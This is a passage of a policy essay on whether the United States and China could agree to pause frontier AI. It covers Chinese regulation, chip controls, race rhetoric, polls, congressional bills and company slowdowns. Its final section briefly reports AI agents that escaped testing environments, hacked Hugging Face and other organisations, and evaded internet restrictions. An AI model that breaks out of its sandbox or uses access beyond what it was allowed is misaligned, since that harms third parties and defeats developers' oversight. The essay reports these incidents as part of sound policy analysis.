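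The Chinese wording makes the reply sound more like a defence of China. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (吴 and 曹, 2026), the phrase translated as "fear-mongering" literally means "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The question had also mentioned Amodei's claim that Chinese AI threatens American national security, according to Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. So Guo may have been objecting to the description of China as a threat at least as much as to the idea of slowing down. In the published reply, he neither accepted nor ruled out a slowdown by both countries.

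In September the Chinese ministry was replying to Amodei, who runs a company, and not to a formal offer from the US government. President Trump opposed a slowdown. Twelve days after that reply, the ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, Mint reported. The reply therefore shows that the ministry disliked Amodei's proposal and its source, but it is much weaker evidence of how China would answer a formal American offer.

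Chinese companies have put little pressure on their government to slow down. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting, senior Chinese AI executives have generally not supported slower development as a safety measure. Executives in a one-party state have good reason not to get ahead of official policy, so they might say more if the government wanted them to.

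### Whether China has guardrails

Chinese law regulates AI, although a common argument against restraint holds that China has no guardrails and that any American slowdown would therefore hand the technology to reckless developers. Since August 2023, binding rules have covered companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. These companies must meet requirements on training data and output, and those whose services can influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government has also brought AI into its cybersecurity law.

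The claim is closer to the truth for the most dangerous capabilities. The 2023 rules exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, which is the work a pause would have to cover. The government's concerns are also partly political. Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that misuse of AI could threaten political security and ideological stability as well as critical infrastructure.

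A Chinese model that refuses to criticise the Communist Party can still help a hacker. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping British and American testers with software exploits and offensive cyber operations. Users can also remove a model's safeguards once a company has published its weights.

Chinese regulators have discussed the risk of losing control of AI. Mint reports that the cyberspace regulator's updated safety framework stresses monitoring whether the technology could exceed people's ability to control it. But the framework is guidance and does not limit training.

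The Chinese government's power over companies may matter more for a pause than the quality of its current rules. It can require developers to register their algorithms before a launch, so it could probably order them to stop large training runs. Foreign governments would still worry that it was continuing its own projects in secret, and domestic rules cannot reassure them about that.

### Why a pause could look like a freeze

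Amodei called for a slowdown, but he also argued that the United States should keep its lead and tighten its controls on chip exports, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. He also wanted measures to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. The Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" whose real aim was to hold China back. The newspaper is often more combative than the foreign ministry and does not set policy, but a calmer Chinese official could reach a similar conclusion from Amodei's terms.

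If both countries paused frontier AI development tomorrow, the United States would still have better models and most of the chips. American companies could use those models to earn money and improve their products during the pause. If they also continued to add chips, they would restart with a larger advantage in compute. The effect on China would depend heavily on what else the two governments agreed to.

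| Terms of the agreement | Likely effect on China's position |
|---|---|
| American companies slow down, and chip controls tighten | It might catch up, but with fewer chips and less to copy |
| Both countries stop training stronger models, and chip controls stay | It stays second, and falls further behind in compute |
| Both stop training stronger models and stop adding chips | It stays second, but the gap in chips stops growing |
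| A joint ceiling rises at the same rate for both, as in Plan A | It comes close to a tie |

Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), shows how much this could matter to a government that compares its gains with its rival's. Suppose a pause that keeps the chip controls is worth 3 to China and 5 to the United States, and that k, the weight each government gives to the gap, is 2 for both. China's total is 3 − 2 × 2, or −1, so it refuses. If the United States eases the controls and the values become 4 for China and 4.5 for the United States, China's total rises to 3. The American total falls from 9 to 5.5 but is still positive, so both could accept. These numbers are invented, but they show how China could refuse one set of terms and accept another.

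If Plan A appeals to China because it enforces a tie, China would have much less interest in a pause that kept it in second place. A government very frightened of superintelligence might accept second place anyway, but China's leaders have not publicly expressed that degree of fear.

### Chip controls and trust

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and imposed broad export controls on advanced chips in 2022. By early 2026 Nvidia considered itself effectively shut out of China's market for data-centre computing, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). Chinese officials have therefore seen the United States use security as a reason to slow Chinese AI while American companies carried on. They would naturally wonder whether a pause was meant to do the same.

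US export controls on chips make slower development easier to accept for Americans who worry about China catching up, because a rival without chips can't advance as fast. But they also make American requests for restraint look insincere to Chinese officials. Offering to relax the controls might make a pause more acceptable in Beijing, but if the deal collapsed, China would have more compute to race with.

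Export controls also complicate verification. A treaty would need a register of all large groups of chips, but a Chinese company that registered smuggled chips would be admitting that it had helped break American law, and would risk losing its supplier. The United States might have to promise not to punish owners who declared their chips, which would be unpopular with the officials who had spent years trying to stop the smuggling. Inspectors would also need access to factories in China to count the chips that Huawei makes there.

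The controls affect the timing of a deal too. If Epoch's forecast is right and Huawei's output falls from almost 4 percent of Nvidia's to about 1 percent, China's bargaining position on compute will weaken. That would give China reason to seek an agreement soon, while the United States might prefer to wait. These incentives would reverse if Chinese engineers found a way around the memory shortage, and neither government can be sure which will happen.

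### What outsiders cannot know

Public sources cannot rule out a secret Chinese project to build superintelligence. A large one would need chips and electricity, so foreign intelligence agencies might have noticed it, but they might not say so publicly. Published plans also do not show how the government divides its compute between companies, the armed forces and state laboratories. The same is partly true of the United States, though American companies disclose more to investors and journalists.

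Xi's private view of the danger is just as hard to establish. When he calls for human control, he could mean preventing superintelligence from escaping its makers, keeping chatbots from undermining the Party, or both. Many people work on Chinese policy documents before publication, and the leadership does not publish its disagreements.

China has also not had to say what terms it would accept. Outsiders could learn more if the United States made a specific offer, such as equal limits on the largest training runs and some relief from chip controls. A Chinese refusal would still be hard to interpret, because it could come from ambition, distrust or an attempt to get better terms. Acceptance would be easier to believe if China began by declaring chips that American intelligence had not already found.

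## How does talk of a race with China affect American willingness to negotiate?

The United States has not publicly offered China equal limits on training, and the Americans who could make such an offer usually describe AI as a race that one country will win and the other will lose. Critics of this *race framing* think it has made leaders less willing to bargain. Others think leaders talk about a race because they have already decided not to slow down. Both groups can find support in the events of 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times and began to cooperate on AI risks while American officials kept talking about winning.

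### What American leaders have said

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Joe Biden's officials later worried that whoever first built artificial general intelligence would gain lasting dominance, and they restricted chip exports to keep China from building it first. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on relations with China proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build such a system.

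The Trump administration kept describing AI as a race with China but mostly dropped the worry about safety. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Three months later the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

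In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, which opens by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan also calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance (quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025).

Trump went further in September 2026, when much of the industry was discussing whether to slow down. He phoned Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference, and told him that robots would not take over and "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails': Trump warns US must win AI race*. After Xi visited Washington later that month, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American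 lead at a year or more and did not want to share anything with China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

By November he sounded more flexible. "I don't mind guardrails," he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, The Indian Express reports. In his view China had no guardrails, though it does regulate public AI services. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he told Fox News that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The next day he was again saying "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

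Most of these remarks are about the United States holding back alone. Vance worried that China would not pause, and Trump objected to rules he believed China lacked. Neither was responding to a proposal for both countries to stop under inspection, so their words are weaker evidence against a mutual pause than they first seem. Trump's refusal to "open it up" is stronger evidence, because inspectors could not check an agreement without some access to American data centres.

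Trump's two claims about China's position are also hard to reconcile. If the United States leads by a year or more, it could pause for six months on its own and probably still be ahead. A lead of seven months, Epoch AI's average, would leave much less room. Either way, a short pause by both countries would not put the United States far behind China unless China cheated on a large scale.

### How race talk could discourage a deal

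Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were among the first to treat talk of an AI race as a risk in itself. They warned that a race, or even talk of one, could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI that would promote cooperation. There are at least four ways that talk of a race could make American leaders less willing to negotiate.

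Calling AI development a race implies that one country will win, so the prize looks larger and harder to share than it may be. In the simple game described earlier, where catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, racing alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If talk of dominance persuades a president that winning is worth three times as much, that threshold rises to 25 percent. A president who puts the danger at 20 percent would then want to break a pause that he would otherwise have kept. Lawfare has published an argument that the race metaphor is wrong because AI competition has no finish line and rivals quickly copy one another's advances. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve real dominance. But some people consider superintelligence the finish line, and nobody can yet show that a lead in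 building it would be temporary.

Race talk also encourages leaders to assume that the other side will cheat. Kelly and Feng (2026), in *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?*, report that Trump and his advisers expect China to promise restraint, then "flake out" and use the time to overtake the United States. In a stag hunt, this belief is enough to prevent a pause that both sides want. The belief may also be correct, as it was about the Soviet Union, which kept developing biological weapons after agreeing to ban them. Inspections are the usual answer to this suspicion, but a leader who sees the rival as a competitor for technical secrets is likely to resist them too.

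The third effect is on domestic politics. When Bernie Sanders appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for international cooperation on AI, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reports. The essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes race talk as a political tool that restrains regulation at home and reduces international initiatives to statements of principle. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, has said that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. A president who has promised to win would risk looking weak by signing a pause. But a president with a reputation for toughness may be able to sign one without looking weak. Few people could accuse Richard Nixon of being soft on communism when he went to Beijing in 1972.

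American talk of a race also affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If they lose the argument, China will race harder, and the American description of China as a racing rival will become accurate.

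There is little sign so far that American talk of a race has pushed China to race for AGI. In its five-year plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government has not gathered the country's compute into one large project, which a state race for AGI would probably require. Beijing has responded more visibly to American actions, such as chip controls and tariffs, than to American speeches.

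### The missile gap

The best-known case of a race built on a false belief is the "missile gap". After Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts in 1957, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that gave him reason to doubt it, but he did not make them public.

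In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there was no missile gap with the Soviet Union, and the White House disowned the remark. By that autumn satellite photographs had confirmed that the United States was well ahead.

This did not stop the American build-up, which reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam recounts that White House advisers thought 450 would be enough. McNamara agreed but still asked for 950, because he did not think he could survive politically if he asked Congress for fewer. If the story is accurate, the belief in a gap had created political pressure to build more missiles, and that pressure lasted after the belief was gone. Many historians think that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because the Americans now knew how far behind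 he was.

But fear of a missile gap did not prevent all negotiation. The test-ban talks began while that fear was growing, and Kennedy, who had campaigned on the gap, signed the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit missiles until 1972.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who wrote the 2018 paper with Stephen Cave, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing for a decisive lead through superintelligence, and that Americans who insist it is could start such a race. An article in Transformer that draws on later work he co-wrote gives an example from 2017. Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

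The comparison with the missile gap works only in part. American politicians were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but Chinese AI companies are close behind American ones, and some openly want to build AGI. The claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence is doubtful. It will also be harder to settle than the missile gap was, because satellite photographs can't show what a government intends.

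### What surveys and experiments have found

Americans care about leading in AI. In RAND's survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37 percent gave it a 10. Their concern about Chinese leadership was almost identical. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership was more important but were no more worried about China. RAND says this suggests the worry is more about China than about AI. Someone can want the United States to lead and still support a deal that slows both countries down, so the survey doesn't quite support RAND's conclusion that the public agrees with the administration about winning the race.

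In a June survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats said it was important for the United States to lead in AI. A Republican president who compromised with China would therefore disappoint more of his own party's voters than a Democratic president would.

Support for AI weapons rises when people are asked to imagine a rival developing them. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, 39 percent supported the development of AI-enabled weapons and 48 percent opposed it. Support rose to 53 percent for a scenario in which another country was already working on such weapons, and strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 percent. The headline of Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) names China, but as Axios describes it, the question referred only to "another country". The result shows how strongly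 people react to the thought of falling behind, but Gallup's figures don't measure support for a ban that bound both countries, which the same people might also have supported.

The closest thing to a test of race framing is an experiment in the survey by Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, which covered 2,000 American adults in June 2018. Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the survey report, describes the design. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random:

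- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior national security official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Afterwards, people said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even at the risk of a worse arms race. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

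The message about staying ahead of China made little difference to support for military investment or for cooperation. The article with Musk's warning of war reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent but did little to increase support for cooperation. Hawking's warning about the same war had no clear effect. The drop after Musk's warning was one result out of several, so it could be chance, or it could have more to do with Musk than with the argument.

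Even without an article, people weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.05). Most apparently did not see competition and cooperation as opposites, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants a president to negotiate while still talking about winning.

But the experiment only compared different messages about a race. It could not measure the effect of race framing itself, because every participant, including those who read no article, had first read that an arms race was beginning. It also dates from 2018, before most Americans had used anything like ChatGPT.

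The forum post *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a more recent experiment, in which 42 people estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being the president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough, which may have raised their estimates. But the groups were tiny, and predicting that leaders will cooperate is different from wanting them to.

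American voters do not seem to be demanding that their government act alone on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in several countries, found that Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules for AI, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain favoured international rules.

The participants in these studies were ordinary people, not the officials who would negotiate a pause, and none were asked about one. The claim that race talk makes American leaders less willing to bargain with China is therefore untested. In a better experiment, researchers would describe AI as a race to one group but not to another, then ask both groups about a pause that would bind both countries and allow inspections.

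### Or does the talk follow the policy?

If interests drive policy, we would expect leaders to talk about a race whenever it helps them do what they already wanted. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China's ambition to lead. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic debate, finds that officials adopt the language largely because AI has military as well as civilian uses. Critics of this language say it exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors. Both explanations treat the rhetoric as a result of existing interests.

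Recent history gives this view some support, because officials under Biden and Trump used the goal of winning the race to justify opposite policies. Biden's officials thought winning meant reaching AGI first, so they tried to keep advanced chips out of China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, thought it meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack", so selling chips to China could count as winning, as Transformer explains. If race framing determined policy, it should not have led to both. Leaders seem to have chosen a policy on other grounds and then described it as the way to win.

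Trump also has reasons to reject a slowdown that have nothing to do with China. Companies will invest about $1 trillion in data centres this fiscal year, Kelly and Feng report, and this spending is helping to support the American economy. Trump told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He has also called the danger of a takeover a hoax. In the models discussed earlier, a leader who thinks the danger is small will race even if he trusts his rival completely. Even if Trump stopped talking about China, the investment at stake and his disbelief in the danger would probably be enough to stop him from signing a pause.

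Yet race talk can start as an excuse and become a constraint. McNamara knew that there was no missile gap and still felt bound by Congress's belief in one. A later president who was frightened of AI would face voters who had heard for years that slowing down means losing to China. Race talk may therefore matter more for later leaders who have to change course than for the people using it now.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

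The two leaders met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Around the time of the first meeting, the Wall Street Journal reported that the governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Some contact had evidently begun by September, since VOA describes the Washington agreement as one to continue talks.

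Under that agreement, the governments would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel is an autonomous AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country, and that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. The channel was still not operating in mid-November.

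Bessent set out the agenda for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

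After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did issue a joint declaration at the same summit that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

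Biden and Xi had already agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. The Shenzhen version covers far more decisions but binds the two sides less, because neither has to stand by a text.

| Measure | Where and when | Published by the governments? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Lima, November 2024 | Yes | How either side could check |
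| Regular dialogue on AI | Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Whether either country will change anything as a result |
| Channel for AI incidents | Washington, September 2026 | Yes | Which incidents count, and what to disclose |
| Human control of military decisions | Shenzhen, November 2026 | No | What counts as a major action, and how to check |

Trump said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and would work together on regulation. But the two governments have announced no limits on the size of the models either country may train or on how fast either may develop AI.

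The rivalry continued before and during Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent's own department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

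### Which explanation fits?

American contacts with China grew in 2026, so race talk does not simply keep American leaders from negotiating. Bessent is the clearest example. When critics were attacking Sanders for meeting Chinese scientists, Bessent wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. A few months later, he led the American side of the dialogue.

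Still, the two governments might have agreed on more without the race talk, which may limit what negotiators can propose even if it does not stop negotiations. Asked how the United States could work with China and still beat it, Bessent said that these were "two very different" matters and that the rule on human control had "nothing to do with competition", Frudd reports. An official can defend a hotline or a rule about weapons this way, but not a limit on training, because that would restrict the race itself.

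The view that interests come first leads to much the same prediction. Neither country gains from an accidental cyberattack or a war started by a machine, so each has reason to cooperate on preventing them, whatever it thinks of the other. But the United States gains from its lead, or believes it does, and will not bargain it away. Muhammad Amir proposed much the same two measures as an alternative to a pause. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

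The talks may also have grown for reasons that have little to do with AI. The same summits covered tariffs, rare earths, fentanyl and the war in Ukraine, and both leaders wanted to keep a trade truce going. Adding an AI hotline to that long agenda required little of either side.

Between late September and early November, Trump went from refusing to put on the brakes to not minding guardrails. China had not become noticeably weaker or more trustworthy in those six weeks, but Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections. His language therefore seems to have changed with domestic politics, and the softer words did not lead to any limit on development. This fits better with talk following interests than with talk driving them, but it is only one case, and Trump often says different things to different audiences.

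The framing view would have stronger support if a president or senior official were known to have wanted limits but held back for fear of looking weak on China. No such case has come to light in this administration, and a leader who calls the danger a hoax probably doesn't secretly want limits. An American offer of mutual limits from someone who still talked about winning would be evidence against the view. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but neither government has said that limits will be on the agenda.

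Race framing still leaves room for some kinds of pause. A president who believes the United States is at least a year ahead could present a mutual halt as a way to preserve that lead, especially if the chip controls stayed in place. But China would have the least reason to accept those terms, and a president who had promised to win would find it very hard to defend a tie like the one in Plan A.

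## Who inside the United States wants a pause, and who stands in the way?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and about two-thirds have supported a temporary pause when a pollster described one. Some members of Congress want to impose a pause by law, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI say the industry should slow down. All these people can make it easier or harder for a president to sign an agreement with China.

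### What people tell pollsters

*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a 2025 Verasight poll, found that 67 percent of adults favoured a pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed the idea and gave no argument against it, which probably raised support. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found slightly less support for an immediate pause until developers had proved their systems safe. The Institute campaigns for a prohibition, but its figure is close to that of Verasight, a polling firm.

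Most voters still favor caution on AI when pollsters mention China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead, and that more Republicans agreed than disagreed. But regulation is a much smaller step than a pause, and the same polling firm found in 2025 that most voters also wanted to keep the American lead and slow China down.

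CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found similarly mixed views. Most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, yet most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. The United States could do both only if China slowed down too.

| Poll | Sample and date | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,509 adults, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause until regulations are stronger | 67% in favour, 16% opposed, 17% not sure |
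| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 adults, September–October 2025 | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News, in Balara | 1,001 registered voters, December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Change Research, in Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | Majority for stricter rules |
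| CBS News | 2,051 adults, September 2026 | How AI development should proceed | Most want it slower but not stopped |

An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, shows how a campaign against a pause might work. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33 percent, after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Most respondents, 74 percent, also did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. A president who signed such an agreement would therefore have to convince voters, as well as intelligence agencies, that inspectors could detect violations.

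Many Americans also think China is already ahead in AI. They outnumber those who think the United States is ahead by three to one (Pew Research Center, 2026). People who think China is ahead might see a pause by both countries as an agreement to keep the United States in second place, although most estimates put American models ahead.

### Data centres on the ballot

Few voters chose a candidate because of AI. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, who found that AI was "the bottom option at one percent" among the issues behind people's votes in the November midterms. Voters in the CBS News (2026) exit poll most often named the economy as their main issue, followed by the state of democracy. But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports that more than half called AI data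 centres a major factor. These findings are compatible because voters could consider data centres a major factor without naming them as their main issue.

Mills reports that the side opposed to data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans, opposed data centres in their own communities in a survey described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

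These votes don't show support for a pause. When the researchers asked people to explain their opposition, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment and only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) makes the same point about the ballot measures, attributing them mainly to utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A town that turns away a data centre slows the growth of compute a little, but the company can build it somewhere else.

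Neither party has much of an advantage on AI to defend, either. In a September AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). A politician could win votes by opposing a local data centre without taking a position on frontier training.

### What Congress could do

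In September 2026, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Congress left to campaign without passing them. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick way for them to do it.

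On 5 November, two days after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that Democrats had to put a pause on advanced AI development at the top of their agenda "on day 1", along with regulation and a ban on superintelligence. In October, she had already called for an immediate pause after a report of unauthorised AI agents inside customer accounts at major banks, according to *It's a Brave New World* (Roy, 2026). She is an original backer of the Sanders and Casar bill.

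The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) sets out the House bill's terms. The bill generally covers systems that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

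The length of this pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the department. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies within about three months of its creation by Congress in November 2002, but an AI department would have much less to take over. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules. The bill directs American policy towards international agreements and export controls, Roy notes, but the pause itself would start without China. If MIRI is right that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, even setting up the department efficiently could use up much of the American lead.

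Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will take control in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs, hold hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills reach a vote. The two existing bills will expire with the old Congress, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and asked for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*.

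Trump remains in office until January 2029 and can veto any such bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote. Congress cannot make a president negotiate with China, and a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate. Democrats are not united either. Speaking about data centres at the event Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, said he did not think "banning America from building these things is a good idea".

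Congress has more influence over the structural barriers. It could fund verification research through a spending bill that Trump would be reluctant to veto, or require companies to report dangerous incidents. Neither would slow AI development by itself, but both would make a later agreement easier to check. Republicans and Democrats might also agree on these measures more readily, since better monitoring would help the United States watch Chinese companies too.

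States can act without Washington. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The Center is a liberal research institute that wants the U.S. and Chinese governments to discuss a slowdown. An audit in Illinois could reveal that a model is unsafe, but it could not show a developer that its Chinese competitors had stopped development.

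### Companies that would slow down together

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter. They warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve faster than people could understand or control it, and asked the US government to support international efforts to pace automated AI development, in which AI systems help build their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. The Center for American Progress points out that the letter didn't specify how to pace development, which made it easier for people with different ideas to sign.

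Two months later, Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman agreed with it and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, according to ETV Bharat. Some lawmakers thought Amodei had asked for too little. Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) describes their demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

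A slowdown could suit the companies that proposed it. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the strongest models, and they would keep that position if everyone slowed down equally. This may be part of their motive, but it does not explain very well the support from the 1,300 employees or from Musk, whose company is further behind.

Both companies had already stopped some of their work that summer. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The pauses that followed were limited:

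- OpenAI stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities, and for several weeks stopped using its riskier training environments. It described both steps in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
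- In late September, after another agent had evaded internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported the announcement. OpenAI gave no end date, and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Competitors did not treat these stops as a reason for a joint pause. Meta had delayed a model over its own safety and security concerns, but Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. The Center for American Progress found that after the July incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic largely restarted training once they had strengthened their safeguards, and neither had adopted a formal pause to slow frontier development.

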